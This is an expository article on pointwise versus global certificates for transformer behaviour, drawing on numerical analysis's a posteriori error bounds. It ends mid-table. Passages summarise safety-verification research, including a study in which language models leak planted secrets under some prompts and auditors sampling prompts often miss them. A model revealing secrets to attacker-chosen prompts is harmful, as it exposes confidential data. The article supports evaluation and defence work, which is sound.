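# Pointwise certificates versus global guarantees for transformer behaviour

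## What do a pointwise certificate and a global guarantee each promise?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, takes a sequence of text fragments and returns a probability for every fragment that could come next. Developers learn how it behaves mainly by testing it. A *certificate* is stronger than a test result because it is a statement about the model's behaviour together with a mathematical proof. A *pointwise certificate* is a proved bound computed from quantities observed at one input, and it holds only for that input. A *global guarantee* is a proved statement about every input in the model's domain. For large transformers, a global guarantee is often missing or too loose to use, while pointwise certificates can be obtained. It is an open question how much assurance about safety pointwise certificates can provide on their own. Numerical analysts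 have long used a similar pair, the a priori bound derived before a calculation and the a posteriori bound computed after it.

### How a transformer produces text

The input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector of numbers, its *embedding*, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) describes the standard design, in which each layer adds two corrections to the vector at every position. One comes from *attention*, which brings in information from other positions, and the other from a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

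Attention is a weighted average. From each position's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplication with a learned matrix. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of the key's length. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into weights:

a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

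The weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output of attention at a position is the weighted average of the value vectors.

After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a function from token sequences to probability distributions over the next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until an end marker or a length limit stops the loop. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Under *greedy decoding*, the program always takes the most probable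 token, so each prompt has a single response.

### What a certificate contains

Every certificate proves a *specification*, a formal statement of the desired property. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) builds a specification from two conditions, one on inputs and one on outputs. The task is to decide whether the output condition holds for every input that meets the input condition. The input condition may cover a single point or the whole domain, and it accounts for most of the difference between a weak certificate and a strong one.

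A checker is *sound* if it never certifies a false statement, though it may fail to certify a true one. The verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) returns a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive verdict. Inconclusive verdicts arise because verifiers usually work with bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) describes the usual procedure for a classifier. The verifier computes a number that provably lies at or below the smallest margin by which the predicted class beats a rival, over all permitted inputs. If that number is 0.3, no permitted input lets the rival win. If it is −2, the result is inconclusive because the true minimum could still be well above zero, so a missing certificate is weak evidence of a fault.

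Many specifications concern inputs close to a given one, which requires a measure of distance. A *norm* measures the length of a vector. The Euclidean norm of (3, −4) is 5, and its maximum norm, the largest entry in absolute value, is 4. The *ball* of radius ε around an input x₀ is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f over a stated set is the largest factor by which f can magnify a change in its input there, that is, the smallest K for which

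‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K ‖u − v‖

for all u and v in the set. With K = 20, a change of 0.01 in the input moves the output by at most 0.2. The choice of set matters a great deal. The function x² has Lipschitz constant 2 between −1 and 1, 20 between −10 and 10, and none at all over the whole number line. As Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, explains, standard attention behaves in much the same way: it has a finite constant within any ball, and usually none over arbitrary inputs.

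### Four claims about one model

φ(x) means that the model's behaviour at input x meets the specification, and D is the set of all inputs the model could receive. Four claims differ only in the inputs they apply to.

| Claim | Form |
|---|---|
| Pointwise | φ(x₀), for one observed input x₀ |
| Local | φ(x) for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε |
| Distributional | Pr[φ(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from a distribution P |
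| Global | φ(x) for all x in D |

A pointwise certificate can prove things about an input that running the model on it does not show. Computer arithmetic rounds at almost every step, so a run only approximates the function that the weights define. A certificate can bound the distance between the computed result and the exact one. If the program samples its tokens, a run also produces only one of a vast number of possible responses. A certificate can then bound the total probability of bad responses, including those that were not sampled.

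A proof of the local claim is called a *local certificate*. For a language model, the ball often lies in the space of embeddings, where most vectors correspond to no token, so a certificate can cover infinitely many vectors but only one prompt that a user could type.

The distributional claim normally carries a second probability. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to draw N prompts independently from the distribution, count the k on which the system behaves well, and use N and k to compute an interval that contains the true probability of good behaviour with, say, 95% confidence. The δ in the table is the share of inputs on which the model may fail, whereas the remaining 5% is the chance that the sampled prompts give an interval that misses the true probability.

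The global claim implies the local claim for any ball inside D, the pointwise claim for any input in D, and the distributional claim with δ = 0 for any distribution on D. The local claim implies the pointwise claim at every point of its ball. In general, none of these implications can be reversed. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, state that for prompts that might make a model reveal a secret, a bound that holds for every prompt also holds on any subset, but observations on part of the domain do not establish it for the whole domain. However, a single leaking prompt refutes the claim that no prompt leaks.

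A distributional claim does not guarantee the pointwise claim for a particular input, because that input could be among those that fail. The exception is when D is finite and δ is smaller than the probability of its least likely member. Then no input can fail, so the claim becomes global. With 1,000 equally likely inputs, this requires δ below 0.001.

Published work uses the word "certificate" for claims of very different strength, so readers have to check which inputs each one covers. *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026), which concerns a different architecture, uses the word for a bound that needs no input data and holds for every input of a block. One of the records that Andric publishes for the small language model GPT-2 is marked "certified all: true" on the basis of two evaluated prompts. Andric describes the certificates as data-restricted evidence,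 not guarantees for future inputs.

### Fidelity, stability and forbidden outputs

Certificates also differ in the behaviour they concern.

Some of these concern *fidelity* to a reference computation. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (Calver, 2026) saves memory by compressing the keys and values that a language model stores for earlier tokens. At each generation step, and for each of a layer's parallel attention computations, the system bounds how far the output computed from the compressed data can be from the output computed from the 16-bit originals. When its checks fail, it can return to the originals, and such a return to a safer procedure is called a *fallback*. Calver doesn't claim to guarantee the quality of the model as a whole, and fidelity alone can't guarantee it, because a perfect copy of a model that reveals a password will reveal it too.

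Others concern the *stability* of the output under small changes to the input. The standard form is local robustness, which *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines as the highest-scoring class being the same at every input in a ball as at its centre. A stable answer can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier that returns the same class for everything would be certified at every input, and that an input an attacker has already altered can also be certified.

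Stability is also the case where a global guarantee is more than a local certificate repeated at every point. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) considers the natural generalisation, that every pair of nearby inputs receives the same class. No classifier that uses more than one class on a connected domain can satisfy this requirement. A path between inputs of different classes can be divided into steps shorter than ε, and the class must change during at least one of them. Researchers therefore weaken the requirement, either by applying it only to inputs that the network classifies with high confidence or, as Cullen and colleagues describe, by letting the model abstain near the boundary. Both versions compare two runs of the network, so *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) calls global robustness a relational property.

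The remaining kind is the *absence of a forbidden output*, which is the closest to what people usually mean by safety. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) fixes one prompt and a program, the oracle, that labels any complete response as acceptable or not. Its verifier explores the tree of possible responses, most probable first, and maintains proved lower and upper bounds on the total probability of acceptable ones. A prompt counts as safe once the lower bound reaches 0.9, a lenient threshold that allows an unacceptable response up to one time in ten. It counts as risky once the upper bound falls below 0.9, and as open otherwise. For the open-weight model Qwen3-4B, 103 of 300 code-completion prompts were risky, 54 were safe and 143 were open.

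That certificate takes one prompt and considers all its responses, up to a length limit. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, instead fix a response y and seek a number ε_y such that the system produces y with probability at most ε_y for any prompt, including one designed by an attacker. This is a global guarantee about one response. To forbid a whole category of responses, the bound must hold for every member of the category. Nobody can list them all, so Emde and colleagues use a finite dataset of examples. A claim about forbidden outputs can therefore cover all inputs but only a sample of the outputs, or the reverse.

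Fidelity and stability contribute to safety only if the reference computation, or the model's answer at the centre of the ball, is already acceptable, which the certificate does not establish.

### A domain of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of 10 tokens and accepts prompts of exactly three tokens, so it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible inputs. An auditor runs a sound checker on 200 of them and obtains pointwise certificates for 180. The *certified fraction*, the share of checked inputs that receive a certificate, is 180/200, or 90%. The *coverage*, the share of all possible inputs that have some guarantee, is 180/1,000, or 18%. The other 820 inputs have no guarantee, because the checker failed on 20 of them and the auditor did not run it on the remaining 800.

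The two figures can move independently, as some variations on the example show.

| Vocabulary | Possible prompts | Checked | Certified | Certified fraction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 18% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 200 | 180 | 90% | about 2 in 10 trillion |

An auditor can reach a certified fraction of 100% by checking only a few easy prompts. The fraction does not depend on the size of the domain, so a figure of 90% stays the same even if the domain grows by a factor of a trillion. Reporting "90% certified" as though 90% of inputs were safe overstates the guarantee fivefold in the toy case and by a vastly larger factor in a realistic one. If the auditor chose the 200 prompts at random, the result does support an estimate that about 900 of the 1,000 would earn a certificate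 if checked. But this statistical estimate does not help a user whose prompt is among the 820 without a certificate, and an attacker can deliberately choose from those prompts.

Local certificates would cover more prompts. If each of the 180 certificates also held for the 27 prompts that differ from its own in one token, together they would cover the union of 180 sets of 28 prompts. This union contains fewer than 180 × 28 = 5,040 prompts because many prompts belong to several sets.

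Even the certified fraction depends on the checker and the choice of denominator. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified small attention models that tell handwritten zeros from ones. At one perturbation size, an established verifier certified 20.3% of inputs, while theirs certified 77.8% because its bounds were tighter. Those percentages exclude images that the model misclassified, but the percentages for their larger models count such images as failures. The choice of inputs to check is also a convention. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), there is no formal definition of the "relevant" balls, and researchers often use those around the inputs of a test set.

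Feng and Stiller measured what partial coverage can miss. They planted fictitious secrets in two open-weight language models and built a domain of 4,096 prompts for each secret, small enough to run in full under greedy decoding. In 30 combinations of secret and model version, at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. An auditor who tested 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would be expected to see no leak in 41% of those 30 cases, mostly because 13 of them had seven or fewer leaking prompts. Even if none of the 256 prompts leaks, a 95% confidence bound still allows for up to 46 leaking prompts in the domain. If only one prompt leaks, the auditor needs to run 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

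## Why do numerical analysts compute error bounds after the calculation?

Numerical analysts began computing error bounds after each calculation in the mid-twentieth century, because the bounds they could prove in advance, for every problem of a given size, were far too pessimistic to be useful. Similarly, an auditor who cannot prove a guarantee for every prompt may be able to prove something about each prompt that arrives.

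The case that mattered most was the system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a square array of known coefficients, b is a list of known right-hand sides and x is the list of unknowns. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, subtracts multiples of the equations from one another until the last one contains a single unknown, and then works backwards to find the others. Rounding errors can build up because a machine keeps only a fixed number of digits. In *Some Comments from a Numerical Analyst*, Wilkinson (1970) recalls that when he worked with Alan Turing at Britain's National Physical Laboratory in 1946, the bounds in circulation allowed the error to grow in proportion to 4ⁿ for n equations. For 18 equations that factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰, large enough for rounding errors to make every digit of a ten-digit calculation unreliable.

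Wilkinson had reason to doubt this. During the war he had solved 12 equations on a desk calculator, keeping ten digits. The coefficients in his final equation began with four zeros after the decimal point, so he expected about six correct figures. But when he substituted his answer into the original equations, the two sides agreed to all ten. Later, he, Turing and two colleagues solved a system of 18 equations at the laboratory. The two sides again agreed to ten figures, and a further round of correction convinced the group that their first answer had been right to almost six figures.

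So the advance bound was much too pessimistic, and the check by substitution overstated the accuracy by about four digits. A useful bound has to use the result of the check without treating it as a direct measure of accuracy.

### Two bounds for a system of linear equations

The norm of a matrix, ‖A‖, is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. With the maximum norm, it equals the largest sum of absolute values along any row.

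The *a priori* bound starts from a change in the data. Suppose that A becomes A + δA, b becomes b + δb, and the solution moves from x to x + δx. Subtracting Ax = b from the changed system and multiplying by the inverse matrix A⁻¹ gives

δx = A⁻¹(δb − δA x − δA δx)

Taking norms and using ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x‖, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *A priori and a posteriori bounds in matrix computations* arrives at

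‖δx‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) / (1 − κ(A) ‖δA‖/‖A‖) × (‖δA‖/‖A‖ + ‖δb‖/‖b‖)

which holds as long as κ(A) ‖δA‖/‖A‖ is below one. The *condition number* κ(A) = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖ measures how strongly the problem can magnify relative errors in its data. If κ(A) is 10ᵖ and the machine carries t digits, roughly t − p digits of the answer survive.

*An Introduction to the Quality of Computed Solutions* (Hammarling, 2007) gives the example of the equations 99x₁ + 98x₂ = 197 and 100x₁ + 99x₂ = 199, which have the solution (1, 1). Changing the 99 in the first equation to 98.99 changes the solution to (100, −99). The original system's condition number is about 40,000.

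This bound concerns errors in the data, but a computer makes its errors during the calculation. Wilkinson connected the two through *backward error analysis*, which treats the computed answer as the exact answer to a slightly different problem and bounds the difference between the problems. Hammarling and Higham trace his recognition of the method to his work on eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which Ax = λx has a non-zero solution x. On an early computer, the Pilot ACE, Wilkinson had found approximate pairs λ and x, with x of length one, for which the remainder r = Ax − λx was remarkably small. He noticed that (A − rxᵀ)x = λx holds exactly, so the computed pair was an exact solution for a matrix that differed from A by only the size of r. *What Is Backward Error* (Higham, 2020) gives the resulting rule of thumb that the error in the answer is at most about the condition number times the backward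 error. Wilkinson's 12 equations fit this rule, since a backward error near 10⁻¹⁰ and a condition number near 10⁴ would leave six correct figures.

The *a posteriori* bound starts from the answer itself. Let x̂ be any proposed solution, however someone obtained it. Its *residual* is r = Ax̂ − b, the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equations. Since b = Ax, the residual equals A(x̂ − x), and the error is

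x̂ − x = A⁻¹r

The exact inverse is usually as hard to find as the exact solution, so the analyst computes an approximate inverse B and multiplies the residual by it:

Br = BA(x̂ − x) = (x̂ − x) − (I − BA)(x̂ − x)

where I is the identity matrix. Taking norms gives ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖Br‖ + ‖I − BA‖ ‖x̂ − x‖. If ‖I − BA‖ is below one, moving the last term to the left and dividing yields

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖Br‖ / (1 − ‖I − BA‖)

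Everything on the right-hand side of the bound is available once the calculation is over. The condition ‖I − BA‖ < 1 also proves that the system has exactly one solution. If Az = 0 for some z, then z = (I − BA)z, so ‖z‖ ≤ ‖I − BA‖ ‖z‖. Since ‖I − BA‖ < 1, z must be zero. The proof does not depend on how x̂ or B was produced, and a poor B only loosens the bound or makes the condition fail.

### Lost digits and misleading residuals

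A ten-digit machine loses no digits when it solves a linear system whose matrix A has 10⁵ and 10⁻⁵ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each equation has one unknown and dividing by a power of ten only moves the decimal point. Yet ‖A‖ = 10⁵, ‖A⁻¹‖ = 10⁵ and κ(A) = 10¹⁰, so by the rule of thumb no digits would be correct.

The a priori bound is still true here, but it allows for errors that never occur. A relative change of 10⁻¹⁰ in a matrix of norm 10⁵ could change any entry by 10⁻⁵. One entry is itself only 10⁻⁵, so this could reduce it to zero and leave a system with no unique solution. Rounding, however, changes each entry by only a tiny fraction of itself. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains, Robert Skeel therefore proposed a condition number that takes absolute values entry by entry, ‖ |A⁻¹| |A| ‖, which equals 1 for this matrix. The a posteriori bound doesn't need this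 refinement. With b = (3, 7), the machine returns (0.00003, 700,000), and both the residual and the bound are zero.

Residuals can mislead in the other direction. Let

A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.0001]], b = (2, 2.0001)

so that the solution is (1, 1), and consider the guess (2, 0). Then Ax̂ = (2, 2), and the residual is (0, −0.0001). Someone who looked only at the residual would take the guess to be right to about four digits, yet it is wrong by 1 in each component. The inverse of A has entries of about 10,000, large enough to turn a residual of 10⁻⁴ into an error of 1.

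Multiplying the residual r by an approximate inverse B gives a bound on the error, provided that ‖I − BA‖ is less than 1. The exact inverse here is [[10001, −10000], [−10000, 10000]]. Suppose the computer's B has 10001.1 in place of 10001. In the maximum norm, ‖Br‖ is 1 and ‖I − BA‖ is 0.2, so the bound is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, and the true error is 1. If the computer had instead rounded that entry to 10000, ‖I − BA‖ would have been 2 and the method would have given no bound, even though the entry would be off by only one part in ten thousand.

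Residuals are also unreliable for ranking two answers, because the answer with the smaller residual can have the larger error. Hammarling gives the example of the equations 99x₁ + 98x₂ = 1 and 100x₁ + 99x₂ = 1, whose solution is (1, −1). The vector (2.97, −2.99) has a residual of 0.01 and an error of almost 2, while (1.01, −0.99) has a residual of almost 2 and an error of 0.01.

A residual can be used to bound the error once someone has proved a *stability constant*, an upper limit on the error per unit of residual. Sometimes one constant holds for a whole class of problems. If A is symmetric and x has length one, at least one eigenvalue of A lies within ‖Ax − λx‖ of λ. The constant is 1 for every symmetric matrix, so a residual of 10⁻⁴ proves that λ is within 10⁻⁴ of an eigenvalue. Wilkinson (1968), in *A survey of error analysis of matrix algorithms*, points out that the result applies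 to any alleged eigenvector.

### What Wilkinson thought advance bounds were for

Wilkinson produced many of the classic a priori bounds. In the 1968 survey, he said that these bounds reveal an algorithm's basic weaknesses and give some idea of its limits, but that for the user with a particular matrix, "the determination of a posteriori bounds is of much more value."

The survey covers matrix algorithms that work by plane rotations, which leave the length of every vector unchanged. Wilkinson showed that the effects of successive rounding errors in these algorithms at worst add up, and he derived a bound that grows like n² for an n × n matrix. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 4ⁿ is about 10⁶⁰. Others had reduced the power in the bound, but he warned that such refinements should not obscure the simplicity of the argument. He cared more about explaining why rotations are safe, because people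 could use that explanation to decide which algorithms to build. Near the end of his life, in a 1986 article quoted by Hammarling, he wrote that "the primary purpose of the rounding error analysis was insight."

For elimination and its relatives the advance analysis had failed. Wilkinson called it remarkable that nobody had found useful a priori bounds for any such algorithm on a general matrix. People used these algorithms all the same, and could check each result. Given a computed inverse X, they formed E = I − AX and, if ‖E‖ was below one, obtained

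‖A⁻¹ − X‖ ≤ ‖X‖ ‖E‖ / (1 − ‖E‖)

By 1970 a computer could find all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a 100 × 100 matrix in about a minute and then compute rigorous error bounds for them.

Wilkinson added the condition that the program must compute E with extra precision, since otherwise the rounding errors made in computing it may exceed its true size. The problem gets worse as the answer gets more accurate, because Ax̂ and b then agree in nearly every digit and their computed difference is largely rounding error.

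### Error estimators and guaranteed bounds

The term "a posteriori" does not by itself imply a proof, as engineering practice shows. Engineers solve *partial differential equations*, which relate a quantity to its rates of change in space and time, to find the stress in a beam or the flow around a wing. The *finite element method* divides the region into a mesh of small elements and approximates the solution by a simple polynomial on each.

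A typical a priori result for the finite element method has the form error ≤ C hᵖ, where h is the diameter of the largest element. If p is 2, halving h divides the bound by four. But C depends on derivatives of the exact solution, which is unknown, so the bound can't be calculated for a particular run. In *A Posteriori Error Estimation In Finite Element Analysis*, Ainsworth and Oden (1996) say that such estimates give information about convergence and stability, but only a rough indication of how errors behave as the mesh changes. Engineers traditionally judged a simulation by experience and physical argument, and Ainsworth and Oden note that such arguments often proved flawed.

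From the late 1970s, Ivo Babuška and Werner Rheinboldt, among others, developed methods that use the finished solution to approximate the error in each element. A program can then refine the mesh where the estimated error is large. A popular method due to Olgierd Zienkiewicz and Jianzhong Zhu smooths the gradient of the computed solution and uses the difference between the smoothed and original gradients as an indication of error. The numbers these methods produce are called *estimators*. Vejchodský (2005), who traces the term to Alexander Ostrowski in 1940, defines an a posteriori estimator as a computable quantity that "bounds or approximates" the error, so an estimator may approximate the error without bounding it.

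An engineer using an error estimator η may have evidence that the error is usually close to η, a theorem that the error is at most Cη for some unknown constant C, or a theorem in which every constant is known. Only the last gives a *guaranteed bound*. The others can still be very useful for deciding where to refine a mesh, which only requires comparing elements. Ainsworth and Oden report that crude estimates were good enough to locate shock waves in some airflow calculations but "often disastrously inaccurate" when the flow had more complex features, such as the thin layer of slow air next to a surface.

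A later review, *A posteriori error estimation techniques in practical finite element analysis*, assessed whether the field's methods were ready for everyday engineering. It concluded that the practical techniques give no proven bounds, and that the more accurate ones give none that can, in general, be computed efficiently. A pointwise certificate for a transformer has to give a proven bound, so a score that has tracked the error well on past inputs is still only an estimator.

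### Arithmetic that keeps track of its own rounding

A bound on paper is exact, but a computer that evaluates it rounds. *Interval arithmetic* deals with this by replacing each number with an interval that contains it. The rules for addition and subtraction are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

and for multiplication the program takes the smallest and largest of the four products of endpoints. *Outward rounding* then rounds every lower endpoint down and every upper endpoint up. With three digits, 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334], and three times that becomes [0.999, 1.01], since 1.002 rounds up to 1.01. The result is an *enclosure*, an interval that provably contains the true value, in this case 1.

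Turing was considering interval arithmetic in 1946, according to Wilkinson's lecture. Rump (2010), a review of computer-assisted error bounds, finds that several early papers defined the operations without rounding the endpoints properly, so their bounds were not guaranteed. Rump credits Teruo Sunaga, whose 1956 master's thesis at the University of Tokyo introduced outward rounding and much of the later theory. The thesis was handwritten in Japanese, and few people noticed it. Ramon Moore's 1962 doctoral thesis made the method popular.

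The main weakness of interval arithmetic is the *dependency problem*. If x lies in [0, 1], the rule for subtraction gives x − x the interval [−1, 1], although the answer is always zero. The rule treats the two operands as unrelated numbers with the same range. How much this widens the result depends on how the programmer writes the formula. For x between 0 and 1, the function x − x² takes values from 0 to 0.25, and three equivalent formulas for it give three different enclosures.

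| Formula | Enclosure for x in [0, 1] |
|---|---|
| x − x² | [−1, 1] |
| x(1 − x) | [0, 1] |
| 0.25 − (x − 0.5)² | [0, 0.25] |

The last formula gives the exact range because x occurs only once. Attention can have the same problem with repeated variables, since each score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax. Splitting the interval into shorter pieces also narrows the enclosures but requires more computation.

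Rump blames the poor reputation of interval arithmetic partly on enthusiasts who oversold it and partly on careless use. One of his examples is x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0, whose smaller root is very close to −10⁻⁸. In ordinary double precision, which carries about 16 digits, the standard quadratic formula returns −0.745 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 25% off, and gives no warning. In interval arithmetic, the same formula returns the interval from −1.491 × 10⁻⁸ to −0.745 × 10⁻⁸, which contains the root but is too wide to be very informative. An equivalent formula that avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers gives a good answer in either arithmetic. The user cannot conclude from the wide interval that the problem is sensitive, because the arithmetic may have caused the width.

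### How a computation becomes a proof

Replacing every ordinary operation in a program with an interval operation usually fails. Rump argues that interval Gaussian elimination breaks down even for small, well-conditioned random matrices, because the dependency problem widens the intervals at every step. In successful methods, a mathematician instead formulates a theorem whose assumptions a program can check. If the check succeeds, the theorem's conclusion is true, but Rump writes that "nothing can be said" if it fails.

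The bound for linear equations fits this pattern. The program can find x̂ and B in fast ordinary arithmetic with no guarantee, and use rigorous arithmetic only to enclose Br and ‖I − BA‖. If the check passes, the error bound follows from the theorem. In the example above, rounding one entry of B made the check fail, although the system had a solution that was easy to find. Rump aims for such methods to take at most about ten times as long as the best ordinary algorithms.

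Verification methods can solve only *well-posed* problems, those with a unique solution that changes continuously with the data, and better hardware does not remove this limit. A program can prove that a matrix has an inverse, but in general it cannot prove that a matrix has none, because every matrix without an inverse has matrices with inverses arbitrarily close to it. For the same reason, a checker that works with enclosures can prove that one logit exceeds another, but it generally cannot prove that two logits are exactly equal.

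Agreement between calculations is no substitute for a check. Rump constructed the expression

f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b)

with a = 77617 and b = 33096, for IBM mainframes of the 1980s. Evaluated at three precisions, it gave:

| Precision | Approximate decimal digits | Computed f |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 8 | 1.172603 |
| Double | 17 | 1.1726039400531 |
| Extended | 34 | 1.172603940053178 |

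The true value is −0.827386…, so even the sign of the computed result is wrong. Everything before the final fraction adds up to exactly −2, but some of the terms are close to 10³⁷, so a machine loses the −2 unless it carries about 37 digits. At all three precisions the large terms happened to cancel to zero, leaving only a/(2b), or about 1.1726. A user who raised the precision and watched the digits settle would have become more confident in a wrong number. Interval arithmetic at the same precisions would have returned an interval too wide to be useful, but it would have contained the true value. The problem is not limited to old hardware, since Rump gives a similar expression that fails in the same way in the standard arithmetic of modern machines.

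He is equally strict about software with a good record. He does not count a solver for linear equations as a verification method, even though it proved reliable in millions of examples, because it is not claimed to be right every time. He also believes that today's libraries compute functions such as the exponential correctly to at least the second-to-last bit, but a verification method may not use them as they stand because nobody has proved that accuracy. This restriction matters for transformers because softmax consists largely of exponentials.

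A verified solution can still be wrong for the original problem. Rump takes an equation that models a heated metal strip and, as is usual, replaces it with a finite system of equations on a grid. His program proves that this system has a solution within very narrow bounds. That solution is asymmetric, but a theorem shows that the original equation's only non-trivial solution is symmetric, so the verified solution is far from it. The proof is correct, but it covers only the grid equations.

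### Checking neural networks that solve differential equations

Engineers and scientists now also train neural networks to solve differential equations, for example to return the temperature at a given position and time. In *Trustworthy AI in Numerics*, Haugen, Stepanenko and Hansen (2025) apply the a posteriori method to such networks, for a reason similar to Wilkinson's. A bound derived before training would have to account for the whole training process, which searches a complicated loss landscape for good weights. They call this nearly impossible in practice. They also cite results showing that, for some standard optimisation problems whose data a computer receives only approximately, no algorithm can reliably find a solution beyond a certain threshold of accuracy. A proof that good weights exist therefore does not show that training found them.

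Their main example is the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = κΔu, where u is the temperature, κ here is the rate at which heat spreads, and Δ adds up the second derivatives in space. Let g be the initial temperature and v the network's approximation, built so that it is correct on the boundary. If d counts the dimensions of space and time together, then at every moment

‖u − v‖ ≤ (√d / (π√κ)) ‖∂v/∂t − κΔv‖ + ‖v(·, 0) − g‖

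Each norm is the square root of the integral of the squared function. The two terms on the right are the residuals for the equation and the starting temperature, and neither contains the unknown u. The factor in front is an explicit stability constant.

The program must still compute two integrals rigorously. It divides the domain into small boxes and evaluates the residual at the centre of each. It then bounds how much the residual can change inside each box, using limits on the network's derivatives. It finds these limits layer by layer, by bounding how far the input to each artificial neuron can move within the box and checking whether that input could cross zero, where the neuron's behaviour changes. If the total is below the required tolerance, the program accepts the network. Otherwise it halves the boxes and tries again. It may run forever on a single network, even one that is accurate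 enough, because the residual can stay above the tolerance when the error does not. Haugen and colleagues prove that, given a sequence of networks that approaches the true solution closely enough, derivatives included, the program eventually accepts one.

The test used a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, for one dimension of space and one of time. On the finest grid, with about three billion boxes, the integral for the equation took roughly ten hours on one graphics processor. The squared residual for the equation was about 0.0000134, with a proved error below 0.0000007. The squared residual for the starting temperature was about 1.025. Putting both into the inequality guarantees an error of at most about 1.02, but the starting temperature itself has norm 1, so a function that returned zero everywhere would have had a bound of 1. The experiment therefore demonstrates rigorous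 bounds on residuals but does not certify an accurate solution. Computing time is a more serious obstacle for larger models, because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

### When a bound is computed and what it covers

A bound is a priori or a posteriori depending on whether it comes before or after the calculation, and global or pointwise depending on how many cases it covers. All four combinations occur.

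| | One case | A whole class or domain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the calculation | The condition-number bound for one matrix | The 4ⁿ bound for all systems of n equations |
| After the calculation | The residual bound for one proposed solution | The bound on a trained network's error over all of space |

The bottom-right entry covers the whole domain only in the root-mean-square sense, so the network could still be badly wrong in a small region.

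Training a neural network and running it are separate calculations, so whether a bound is a priori or a posteriori also depends on which calculation is meant. A bound computed from the trained weights is a posteriori with respect to training but a priori with respect to any later run, and it may hold for every input.

Most a posteriori bounds rely partly on something proved in advance. The eigenvalue bound combines a residual computed for one matrix with a constant of 1 that holds for all symmetric matrices. A certificate for a language model can have the same structure. Suppose an analyst has proved that rounding changes each logit by at most 0.05 on every input. On one prompt, the top token's computed logit leads its nearest rival by 0.3. Rounding can have shifted the two logits by at most 0.1 relative to each other, so the lead in exact arithmetic is at least 0.2. This is a pointwise certificate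 that greedy decoding would choose the same token without rounding error. Although the 0.05 bound holds for every input, the certificate covers only this prompt because it depends on the prompt's lead. On another prompt the lead is 0.08, which is too small for the bound to rule out a different choice. The certificate also becomes less useful as the proved bound gets larger. If the analyst could prove only a bound of 5, the lead would have to exceed 10.

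## How tight can a bound be if it must hold for every input to a transformer?

The certificate in the last example relied on a proof that rounding changes each logit by at most 0.05 on every input. For real transformers, the bounds researchers can prove for every input tend to be far larger than any change they measure. Sometimes the model is that sensitive at some input, so no proof can lower the bound. At other times the proof overestimates the worst case, typically because it combines the worst behaviour of many layers as though a single input could cause all of it.

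### One query and two keys

A very small attention function already shows how much sensitivity can vary from input to input. Suppose that a query q attends to two keys, a and −a, that all three are single numbers, and that the values equal the keys. The scores are qa and −qa, so softmax gives the first key the weight

p = exp(qa) / (exp(qa) + exp(−qa))

and the second key the weight 1 − p. The output is the weighted average of the values:

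pa − (1 − p)a = a tanh(qa)

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, and most of the rise happens close to zero. The sensitivity of the output to the query is the derivative with respect to q,

a² sech²(qa), where sech(x) = 2 / (exp(x) + exp(−x))

Let a be 10. At q = 0 both keys have the same weight, and the sensitivity is 100. At q = 1 the second key has only about two billionths of the weight, and the sensitivity is about 8 × 10⁻⁷. Since sech² falls as its argument moves away from zero, the sensitivity for q between 0.5 and 1.5 is largest at 0.5, where it is about 0.018.

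The global figure for this function is therefore 100, the local figure for a ball of radius 0.5 around q = 1 is 0.018, and the pointwise figure at q = 1 is 8 × 10⁻⁷. The table shows what each implies when the query moves away from 1.

| New q | True change in output | Pointwise sensitivity × distance | Local bound | Global bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0018 | 10 |
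| 0.5 | 0.0009 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.009 | 50 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | none | 100 |

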